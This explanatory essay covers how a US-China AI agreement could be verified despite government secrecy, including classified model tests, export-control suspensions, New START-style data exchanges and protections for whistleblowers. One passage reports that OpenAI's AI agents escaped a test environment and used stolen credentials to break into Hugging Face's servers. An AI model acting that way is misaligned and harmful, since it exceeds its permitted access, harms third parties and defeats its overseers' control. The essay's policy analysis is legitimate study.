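### The classified test for American models

In June 2026 the US government set up a partly secret process for deciding which AI models needed special attention. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409, 2026) told several agencies to develop a classified test of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are dangerous enough to become "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order states that it creates no compulsory licence.

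The law firm Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts the classified test with the European Union's AI Act, which publishes its criteria for sorting AI systems by risk. Keeping some of the test secret makes sense because it might include unpatched software flaws, and because a developer that knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them. But China could not hold the United States to a limit on "covered" models without knowing what counted as covered. An agreement would need its own threshold, or a test that both governments could examine.

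The administration completed the voluntary framework in August but kept it secret too. The administration would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued for the records and reached an agreement with the government in September. The White House's cyber office still declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Reed (2026), in *White House withholds AI testing framework records*, reported that all 30 records were withheld.

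The framework could affect foreign testers as well as the American public. Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Britain's AI Security Institute helped test the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 before its release. If the framework restricts such work, even a close ally may lose access that a treaty would have to give a rival.

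Outsiders may also be losing evidence they used to have. In *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, Hsiao (2026) described reports that the administration had told a testing body linked to the Commerce Department to stop publishing its findings on leading models. Those findings gave other governments an official account of what American models could do, though they could not have shown whether a lab was hiding a training run.

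### How did the government withdraw two models?

On 12 June 2026, ten days after the executive order, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a confidential letter ordering it to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most advanced models. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reported that, to be sure of complying, the company had to disable both models for every customer.

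The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known US use of export controls of this kind. On 30 June the department withdrew the requirement, including for foreigners in the United States, in a letter quoted in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cyber Security News, 2026). The government had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

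A government that can stop a company's leading product in one evening can probably enforce parts of a treaty at home. The withdrawal was easy to verify, because customers worldwide lost access. But a foreign government could not have told whether officials acted because they had found a dangerous flaw or because they wanted to reserve the models for American use. Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a way of getting round Fable's safeguards, but the letter gave no details and the company had received only verbal evidence.

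The legal argument also matters for inspectors. Commerce cited a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, but applied its order to foreigners of every nationality. The Harvard Law Review essay questions whether Commerce had the authority. A person who asks a model a question receives an answer, not the weights, design or code, so it is hard to call this a release of the technology. Commerce might reply that a rival with enough answers can train an imitation. The essay responds that engineers can sometimes work out the original code from finished software, but the rules do not treat showing the software to a foreigner as an export.

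If the essay is right, a Chinese inspector could test an American model through an ordinary connection without an export licence, though examining the weights might require one. If Commerce is right, every test question might need a licence. Even if the department was wrong to apply the rule it cited to everyone, that rule could still cover an inspector from Chinese military intelligence. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the order, but the government withdrew the order a week later, so companies still do not know how far this power extends.

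### Can anyone confirm a finding that stays secret?

In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at both companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose. They did not publish their methods, name the affected algorithms or give the exact dates of the discoveries.

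The government had mentioned the discoveries three days earlier. In a joint statement, the NSA and two other agencies judged that recent advances did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat". But the NSA also urged the operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer encryption (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). Without the details, outsiders could not judge for themselves how urgent the problem was.

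Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, then confirmed part of the story. He told journalists that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use, but he would not identify them. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reported that the centre had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels.

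So a second government was able to vouch publicly for a secret finding without revealing how to exploit it. An inspection agency might similarly examine a lab's records and announce only whether the lab had complied.

But Britain is one of America's closest intelligence partners. China would have much less reason to believe a British official, as would the United States to show its evidence to a Chinese one. A mathematical discovery is also unusually easy to confirm, because an expert who has the argument can check it without knowing anything else about the lab. Sometimes the discoverer can prove the claim without revealing the argument. Someone who claims to have broken a signature scheme, for example, can ask a sceptic to choose a message and then forge a signature on it. A lab can't use a challenge like this to prove that it hasn't secretly trained a model.

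The missing details also matter to verification. Chips sign their attestation reports, and labs hash their records so that later changes can be detected. If the weaknesses affect a signature scheme or hash function in the verification equipment, a government that knows the details might be able to forge evidence that its rival trusts. Neither company has said what an attacker could do, so this is only a possibility. Engineers could reduce the risk by using the newer post-quantum standards, which the companies say do not share the weaknesses. They could also have chips sign each report with two unrelated schemes, so that a forger would have to break both.

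### Why do some people want military-grade labs?

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* argues that no private company can protect superintelligence from a determined state on its own, because only a government has the necessary intelligence services, powers to vet staff and experience of guarding secrets. Aschenbrenner would have researchers work in rooms built for classified material and guard the computing clusters like military bases. The essay predicted in 2024 that the US government would begin running such a project by 2027 or 2028.

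Aschenbrenner mainly wants to keep the methods and weights away from China. He also argues that a secure lead would give the United States time to deal with safety problems and a strong position from which to offer China a deal. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, went further and recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence.

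State control could help verification. The government could open its own sites to inspectors when it chose, whereas inspecting a private company may require new legislation and, if the company objects, a warrant. Congress passed such a law for American chemical plants in 1998, after the United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. A government that ran all frontier research could also represent all of that research in negotiations. At present it would need the cooperation of many companies with different chips, records and lawyers.

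Guarded sites would also give inspectors fewer exits to watch, and security clearances would limit how many people could learn a method and take it elsewhere. These benefits come from authority and security, though, so a government could get most of them without classifying its chip numbers or the existence of its training runs. For instance, it could require private labs to meet the SL5 draft standard and keep records for inspectors.

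A state-run project might also persuade China that it had to start its own before it was too late. Hendrycks and colleagues expect an American Manhattan Project for AI to provoke hostile countermeasures. Supporters of such a project can reply that China may already have one, or will start one whatever the United States does. Secrecy makes that hard to check, because each government would have to guess what the other was doing from its purchases, recruitment and construction.

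Another proposal is the Multinational AGI Consortium (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), an international lab with military-grade security. It would be the only organisation allowed to do the most advanced AI research. Its members would share the work, so they would have less reason to hide the lab's methods from one another. They would still need inspectors to look for covert projects elsewhere, and each would worry that its rivals' staff might take the lab's methods home.

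### What would verifiers lose?

Sales records and company documents helped Epoch AI trace most of the world's frontier AI chips to their owners. If a company sold chips to a classified project, it might have to leave the sale out of its public accounts, and more chips would become impossible to trace.

A government that classified its AI research might alarm its rival by suddenly ceasing to publish, without giving it any information that could reassure it. Secrecy about nuclear research had a similar effect in 1942, when the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that the United States was working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

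Secret programmes also divide information into compartments, so each person knows only what their job requires. This limits the damage one spy can do, but the officials who sign a declaration may not know whether it is complete. During the American-Soviet arms talks that began in 1969, the Soviet general Nikolai Ogarkov asked an American delegate not to discuss Soviet weapons in front of the civilians on the Soviet side, as John Newhouse recounted in *Cold Dawn* (1973). Those civilians could not have vouched for a count of the weapons. An American diplomat might in good faith declare every AI chip they know of and miss the chips in another agency's compartment.

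Classification could also bring military work into buildings that previously held only commercial secrets. Coe and Vaynman's reasoning implies that moving this work onto a commercial cluster could destroy an agreement that both states would otherwise accept.

States could separate military from civilian work, or close the military part to inspectors. The United States has the second option under its agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which lets it keep inspectors away from activities of direct national security significance. In an AI agreement, even a small exemption could matter. Suppose the owner of a 10,000-chip cluster may close 5 per cent of it to inspectors. At 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second each, those 500 chips would reach the limit in MIRI's draft, 10<sup>24</sup> operations, in about 58 days. They would take about 160 years to reach a limit of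 10<sup>27</sup>. Exemptions of this size are therefore tolerable only if the limit is high or the closed chips stay off.

Criminal penalties would make ordinary inspections more difficult too. An engineer who answers an inspector's question about a classified cluster may be committing a crime, and will probably refuse unless a lawyer has approved the answer. In Iraq, American officials took obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. Inspectors of a classified AI project would meet refusals every day, from honest and dishonest hosts alike. (Employees who want to report a violation face the same penalties.)

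### How New START opened secret records

States have exchanged secrets without publishing them. Under the New START treaty, which came into force in 2011, the United States and Russia exchanged lists of their long-range missiles, launchers and bombers every six months. The lists gave locations and a unique identifying number for each weapon, but the public saw little more than the totals.

Inspectors got more sensitive information when they visited a missile base. The host told them how many warheads each deployed missile there carried, and they chose one missile to check. The host could cover the warheads so that inspectors could count them without seeing their exact shape. The treaty allowed up to 18 inspections a year.

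Neither government had to abandon classification. Each gave its rival a fixed set of facts and kept weapon designs, war plans and most other military information secret. A country that stopped providing data could expect to stop receiving it.

An AI agreement could use similar lists for chips, giving each chip's serial number and location. Inspectors could check a few randomly chosen racks against the list, with covers over any cables or labels that would reveal how the lab had arranged its cluster. The governments could authorise their staff beforehand to answer questions about power, chip numbers and the dates of training runs, but not about training methods.

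The comparison is less helpful for rules about what the chips are doing, because a training log may help the other side build a better model, while a warhead count gives no help with warhead design. Records like training logs would need the sealed facilities or trusted hardware described earlier, and the officials responsible for classification would have to approve the equipment as well as the list.

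Governments can also withdraw their permission. Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023, and the United States then stopped sending most of its data. Both countries could still count missile silos from space. If an AI agreement broke down in the same way, satellites would still show the large data centres, but governments could no longer monitor the work inside them.

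## Can whistleblowers reveal violations that secrecy hides?

A satellite can find a data centre and a meter can show that it is busy, but the people who work there may know what it is for. A state that trains a forbidden model needs researchers, engineers, managers and suppliers, and any of them might reveal it.

Baker and colleagues counted the people labs publicly credited for their models. OpenAI listed 287 for GPT-4, not including Microsoft's infrastructure staff, while Meta listed 529 for Llama 3 and Google 1,254 for Gemini. A hidden data centre would also involve others, such as builders, guards and accountants. A secret training run at a declared site would involve fewer people, mainly the researchers and the staff who manage the cluster. A state that wanted to defeat the monitoring hardware would also need rare specialists. One academic estimated that the United States has only 100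 to 200 hardware security researchers, so a verifier might be able to give most of the leading ones a chance to report.

An insider can also expose a false declaration without knowing about any breach. If a lab declares that a training run used 3,000 chips and an engineer remembers it using 9,000, the verifier has something to investigate, even if the engineer doesn't know what the other 6,000 were used for.

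### Rotblat's societal verification

The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project in 1944 and later shared the Nobel Peace Prize for his work against nuclear weapons. *Societal Verification* (Rotblat, 1993) considers how the world could enforce a treaty abolishing nuclear weapons. Instruments and inspectors could already verify cuts down to a few per cent of existing arsenals. But once every other country had disarmed, even a few hidden bombs would give their owner great power, so verification would have to be nearly perfect.

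Rotblat wanted citizens to report violations that secrecy would otherwise hide. The treaty would require each country to make reporting a violation to an international authority both a legal right and a civic duty, so that it no longer counted as treason. Scientists would also keep a register of colleagues with relevant skills and notice when they changed jobs or stopped publishing.

The proposal drew on ideas from the 1950s and 1960s. The physicist Leo Szilard had suggested a tax-free reward of a million dollars, which the accused government would pay but get back if the tip proved false. Lewis Bohn, a RAND researcher, wanted to make it a crime to hide a violation from the inspection agency.

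In a 1958 poll in six countries, at least half the people interviewed in each country said they would report a secret attempt to make nuclear weapons. Among scientists and engineers, 84 per cent said they would, compared with 69 per cent of others. But all six countries were democracies, and the people polled did not face the risk of prison that a real whistleblower might.

Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's nuclear centre at Dimona, took that risk in 1986 when he gave the *Sunday Times* photographs of an underground plant that separated plutonium for weapons. American inspectors had visited Dimona repeatedly in the 1960s without finding it. Before the newspaper published the story, an Israeli agent lured Vanunu from London to Rome, where others abducted him. He spent 18 years in prison, more than 11 of them in solitary confinement, and after his release in 2004 Israel still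 would not let him leave the country. Israel had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so Vanunu did not expose a breach of it, and no treaty body had a duty to protect him.

Later work has used Rotblat's term more broadly. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Redefining Societal Verification* explores how social media analysis and commercial satellite images could help outside experts contribute to verification. Those methods endanger fewer people, but they depend on what a state leaves visible.

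### How likely is it that somebody would report?

The formula for random checks, 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, also gives the chance that at least one person reports a violation, where *n* is the number of people who know about it and *p* is each person's independent chance of reporting it. If 200 people know and each has a 1 per cent chance of reporting, the chance of at least one report is about 87 per cent. If a secret programme is compartmentalised so that only 20 people know, the chance falls to about 18 per cent.

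| Chance that each person reports | 20 people know | 200 people know | 1,000 people know |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.1%** | 2% | 18% | 63% |
| **1%** | 18% | 87% | Over 99.9% |
| **5%** | 64% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The longer a covert project runs, the more likely a whistleblower is to expose it. If each person who knows about a project has a 1 per cent chance of exposing it each year, a project that 20 people know about has a 63 per cent chance of exposure over five years. A covert project that could finish in a few months would be much less likely to be exposed by its own staff.

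The formula overstates the chance of a report because colleagues do not decide independently. They hear the same justification from the same managers, and they all see what happens to the first person who complains. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the staff accept the project as necessary for national security and nobody reports it. Otherwise, each person independently has a 2 per cent chance of reporting. Each person's overall chance of reporting is still 1 per cent, but the chance of at least one report from 200 people falls from 87 per cent to about 49 per cent, and adding more people could not raise it above 50 per cent.

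States also choose whom to tell. Harack and colleagues consider whistleblowing useful when the stakes are low but severely limited when they are high, because a state could employ only loyal people or keep witnesses away from the verifier. The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme supports this view. It employed tens of thousands of people and violated the Biological Weapons Convention for about 14 years before a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989 and described it. Most of the staff probably knew little about its purpose, but the case still suggests that 1 per cent could be far too optimistic.

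AI may further reduce the number of witnesses, but Baker and colleagues expect some people to remain as managers, builders and overseers even if AI systems do all the engineering. They also suggest that a treaty could require those AI systems to refuse forbidden work and report it. A state could remove that behaviour, but the people it needed to do so could report the removal.

### What would a treaty offer whistleblowers?

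Harack and colleagues mention giving staff safe opportunities to report violations and giving the verifier the right to interview anyone in an agreed group. MIRI's draft agreement, by Scher and colleagues, is much more detailed. Its Article X protects employees, contractors, officials and suppliers who report violations in good faith, as well as relatives and close associates who are at risk. Governments could not dismiss, prosecute or imprison any of them over such reports, and mistreating them would itself violate the agreement. Any confidentiality contract that restricted such reports would be void. Member states would offer whistleblowers and their families asylum, travel documents and safe transit.

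Scher and colleagues point out that nothing in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty or its safeguards protects an informant whose own government retaliates. As precedents for asylum, they cite American laws that admitted up to 100 defectors a year from 1949 and up to 750 Soviet scientists in 1992. They think the 1951 Refugee Convention might need to be amended to clearly cover AI whistleblowers.

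The draft does not promise rewards, because a government might see them as paying its citizens to betray their country. Baker and colleagues are more open to rewards. They note that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, awarded whistleblowers about $600 million in 2023. But those whistleblowers were reporting companies to their own government.

Article X also has a serious gap, because it requires the coalition's technical body to protect whistleblowers' identities but also to give the United States and China all the information it receives, without filtering. Read literally, this means that the US government would receive an American's report of an American violation. Even if the body removed the whistleblower's name, the details might identify them. Negotiators would have to exempt whistleblowers' reports from the sharing rule, at least until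 the whistleblower was safe.

### What stops people from reporting now?

Contracts are often the first obstacle to whistleblowing. In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had threatened to cancel shares that departing employees had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, refused to sign, although he expected to lose most of his family's wealth. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had never taken back anyone's shares. OpenAI dropped the threat and released most former employees from the promise.

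The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which VentureBeat reproduced in full. They asked AI companies to stop punishing criticism about risk and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. They also argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because they focus on illegal acts, while many AI risks were not yet regulated. A treaty could partly solve that problem, since training runs above the limit would be illegal once countries wrote it into national law.

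In July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements had also restricted reports to federal authorities. A letter published by Senator Schatz's office noted that OpenAI required its suppliers to protect whistleblowers from retaliation, and asked whether the company did so itself.

Trade-secret law is a second obstacle. A 2016 American law lets employees reveal a trade secret in confidence to a lawyer or a federal, state or local official in order to report a suspected crime. It does not mention foreign governments or treaty bodies. An employee who gave a training log to a Chinese inspector might face prosecution for economic espionage, which carries up to 15 years in prison.

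If a project is classified, a whistleblower can lawfully report violations only to their own government. An American intelligence employee can complain to an inspector general, an internal watchdog, and through that office to Congress's intelligence committees. The inspector general or the committees might stop a violation by a single agency or company. But if the president had ordered it, they would have to challenge their own government, and they could not simply tell China. A treaty that voided private contracts would therefore help little unless each country also changed its secrecy laws to let staff report to the treaty body.

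### Which laws protect AI whistleblowers?

Recent laws and proposals give AI workers more protection, but they were not written for a treaty:

| Law | Status | Whom it protects | Where they can report |
|---|---|---|---|
| **California's SB 53** | In force since January 2026 | Mainly staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | State attorney general, federal authorities, or responsible people inside the company |
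| **AI Whistleblower Protection Act** | Federal bill, introduced in May 2025 | Employees and contractors who report AI dangers, legal violations or security lapses | Federal authorities, Congress, or the employer |
| **EU whistleblower rules** | Cover breaches of the AI Act since August 2026 | People who learn of a breach through their work | The employer, national authorities or EU bodies; the public in limited cases |

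California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from using contracts or company rules to block the reports it protects. Large developers must also give the staff it covers an anonymous internal channel for reporting. But an ordinary engineer who noticed an undeclared training run might fall outside these provisions and have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

The federal bill would protect more people and stop employers from making them sign away their rights. Among other things, it covers reports of any security weakness that could let foreigners obtain American AI technology. It would thus protect an employee who warned that China might steal a model, but not one who told a Chinese inspector about a forbidden training run.

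The European whistleblower rules are broader, and the EU's AI Office has its own channel for anonymous tips. But the rules do not override national protections for classified information, and the AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military or national security purposes. A covert state project would probably fall outside both the whistleblower rules and the Act.

These laws could still help a treaty indirectly. If the United States made the treaty's limits part of its own law, an employee could report a violation to American officials, who could investigate and inform the other parties. The rival would have to trust those officials not to suppress the report.

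### Why did OpenAI dismiss three safety researchers?

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said a thorough investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (quoted in CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reported both sides' accounts. OpenAI denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out, and said it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust".

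Korbak said OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate a July incident in which its AI agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. He said that talking to METR was his job and that OpenAI gave him no further details. Balesni was working with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety before its near-term corporate interests. In the letter, the researchers warned that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly, and urged the company to keep its promise to admit outside safety monitors.

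Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not said publicly what information the researchers shared or which rule they broke. A company can have good reason to dismiss employees who mishandle secrets, even if they shared them with a safety organisation. But even if these dismissals were justified, other employees may now hesitate to answer an evaluator's questions.

SB 53 might not have helped, because its list of protected recipients does not include private evaluators such as METR. An employee who tells METR about a danger may therefore have less protection than one who tells the attorney general. Under a treaty, staff would need written rules about what they could tell each recipient, and someone other than their employer would have to settle disputes about whether they had broken them.

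### Could somebody report from inside China?

Rotblat argued that even a dictatorship might find it hard to silence everyone. A dictatorship that joined the treaty would have to accept international monitoring offices, and refusing would invite suspicion. The verifier would need only a few genuine reports to start an investigation.

Iraq gives this argument some support. In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of Iraq's weapons programmes, defected to Jordan and spoke to UN inspectors. Iraq then handed over a large collection of weapons documents that it had hidden. Kamel returned home six months later, and gunmen killed him within days.

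China does encourage some insiders to speak. In 2019 its cabinet called for rewards and protection for people who report serious violations by companies. Insiders also complain without official approval. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *INSIDE AI #16* covered an anonymous whistleblower who claimed to have worked on Huawei's Pangu model and alleged that a team had copied competitors' models. Huawei denied copying.

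Reporting the Chinese state to a rival is much more dangerous. Chinese law allows life imprisonment, or death in the gravest cases, for illegally giving state secrets to foreigners. American espionage law also carries very severe penalties, but an American can more easily turn to independent courts, opposition politicians or the press. Asylum would help a Chinese researcher who was already abroad, but it would do little for one whose passport the authorities had taken, or for relatives who could not leave.

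Whistleblowers would therefore probably expose more American violations than Chinese ones. The United States might reasonably refuse to count a lack of reports from China as evidence that China is complying, and a treaty that relied mainly on whistleblowers would put the United States at a disadvantage.

### How would a verifier check a tip?

To check Vanunu's account, the *Sunday Times* had Frank Barnaby, a physicist who had worked at Britain's nuclear weapons laboratory, question him about the plant and study his photographs. Investigators following up an AI tip could likewise ask the whistleblower for details that only an insider should know, such as who managed the cluster or how many chips failed in a given week, and compare the answers with the lab's declarations.

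The verifier could then use the sealed records described earlier. Random checks are unlikely to catch a single violation among a billion records, but with a tip that gives the site and the hour, the verifier would know which records to examine. The verifier could check the claim without relying on one person's word or needing the whistleblower to smuggle out any code.

An inspection should come later, because it is expensive and intrusive. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. If 2 per cent of them made a mistaken or malicious report each year, the verifier would receive 100 such reports. The draft agreement allows 20 surprise inspections a year in each country, or 40 in the United States and China together. Each inspection would also need the consent of every member of an executive council that includes both countries, so either could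 block an inspection of its own site.

False tips can do great damage. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an Iraqi defector code-named Curveball told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile factories for biological weapons. The US government used his claims to help justify the war, although American analysts had relied mainly on German reports of the interviews. The factories did not exist, and Curveball later admitted inventing the story.

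A government might also plant informants. It could send a false tip to get inspectors into a rival's sensitive site, or flood the reporting channel with false reports so that nobody believed a genuine one. Rotblat expected such hoaxes and proposed ignoring anonymous reports, investigating each reporter and punishing deliberate lies. Baker and colleagues would pay rewards only for allegations that somebody else could confirm. Ignoring anonymous reports would silence the people in most danger. The verifier could instead accept an anonymous report as a reason to look at sealed records, but require a known source before requesting an inspection.

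National intelligence agencies might withhold good evidence to protect a source, a problem that Harack and colleagues call the disclosure dilemma. Disclosure could get a human source killed.

### How could a channel protect both secrets and people?

Baker and colleagues propose that labs regularly send relevant staff to a nearby office guarded by the verifier. Internet privacy tools are not enough to protect somebody whose computer the state has hacked or whose screen it watches. If every employee visits for the same length of time, a visit does not identify anyone as a whistleblower.

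In the office, the employee would use a closely guarded computer to read the lab's declarations about their own work. Representatives of both sides would be in the room but could not see the screen. The verifier could take a hash of the declarations to check that the lab had not shown its staff a different version. Both governments would agree in advance on the questions the verifier could ask. If the verifier pressed for trade secrets, the employee could tell the lab.

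A whistleblower's report could be very short. Suppose an employee fills in a form by choosing one of ten kinds of violation and one of 1,000 sites. Those two choices convey about 13 bits of information, less than two typed characters. That is enough to start an investigation but not to describe a training method. The form protects secrets only if the employee cannot also talk privately with the verifier, but a frightened employee may want such a conversation.

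Each government could authorise a few members of the treaty body to receive classified information, so that whistleblowers could tell them more. These members would face criminal penalties for leaks, similar to the penalties that Scher and colleagues describe for nuclear inspectors. They would pass on only the alleged breach, the place and the date. Both governments would have to trust them, and the sharing rule in MIRI's draft would have to exempt what whistleblowers told them.

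The verifier could also conceal that it had received a tip. If the treaty let it choose which sealed records to inspect without giving a reason, it could request the suspicious record along with a hundred random ones, and the audit would look ordinary to the lab. But if the audit uncovered a violation that only 20 people knew about, the state would still have a short list of suspects.
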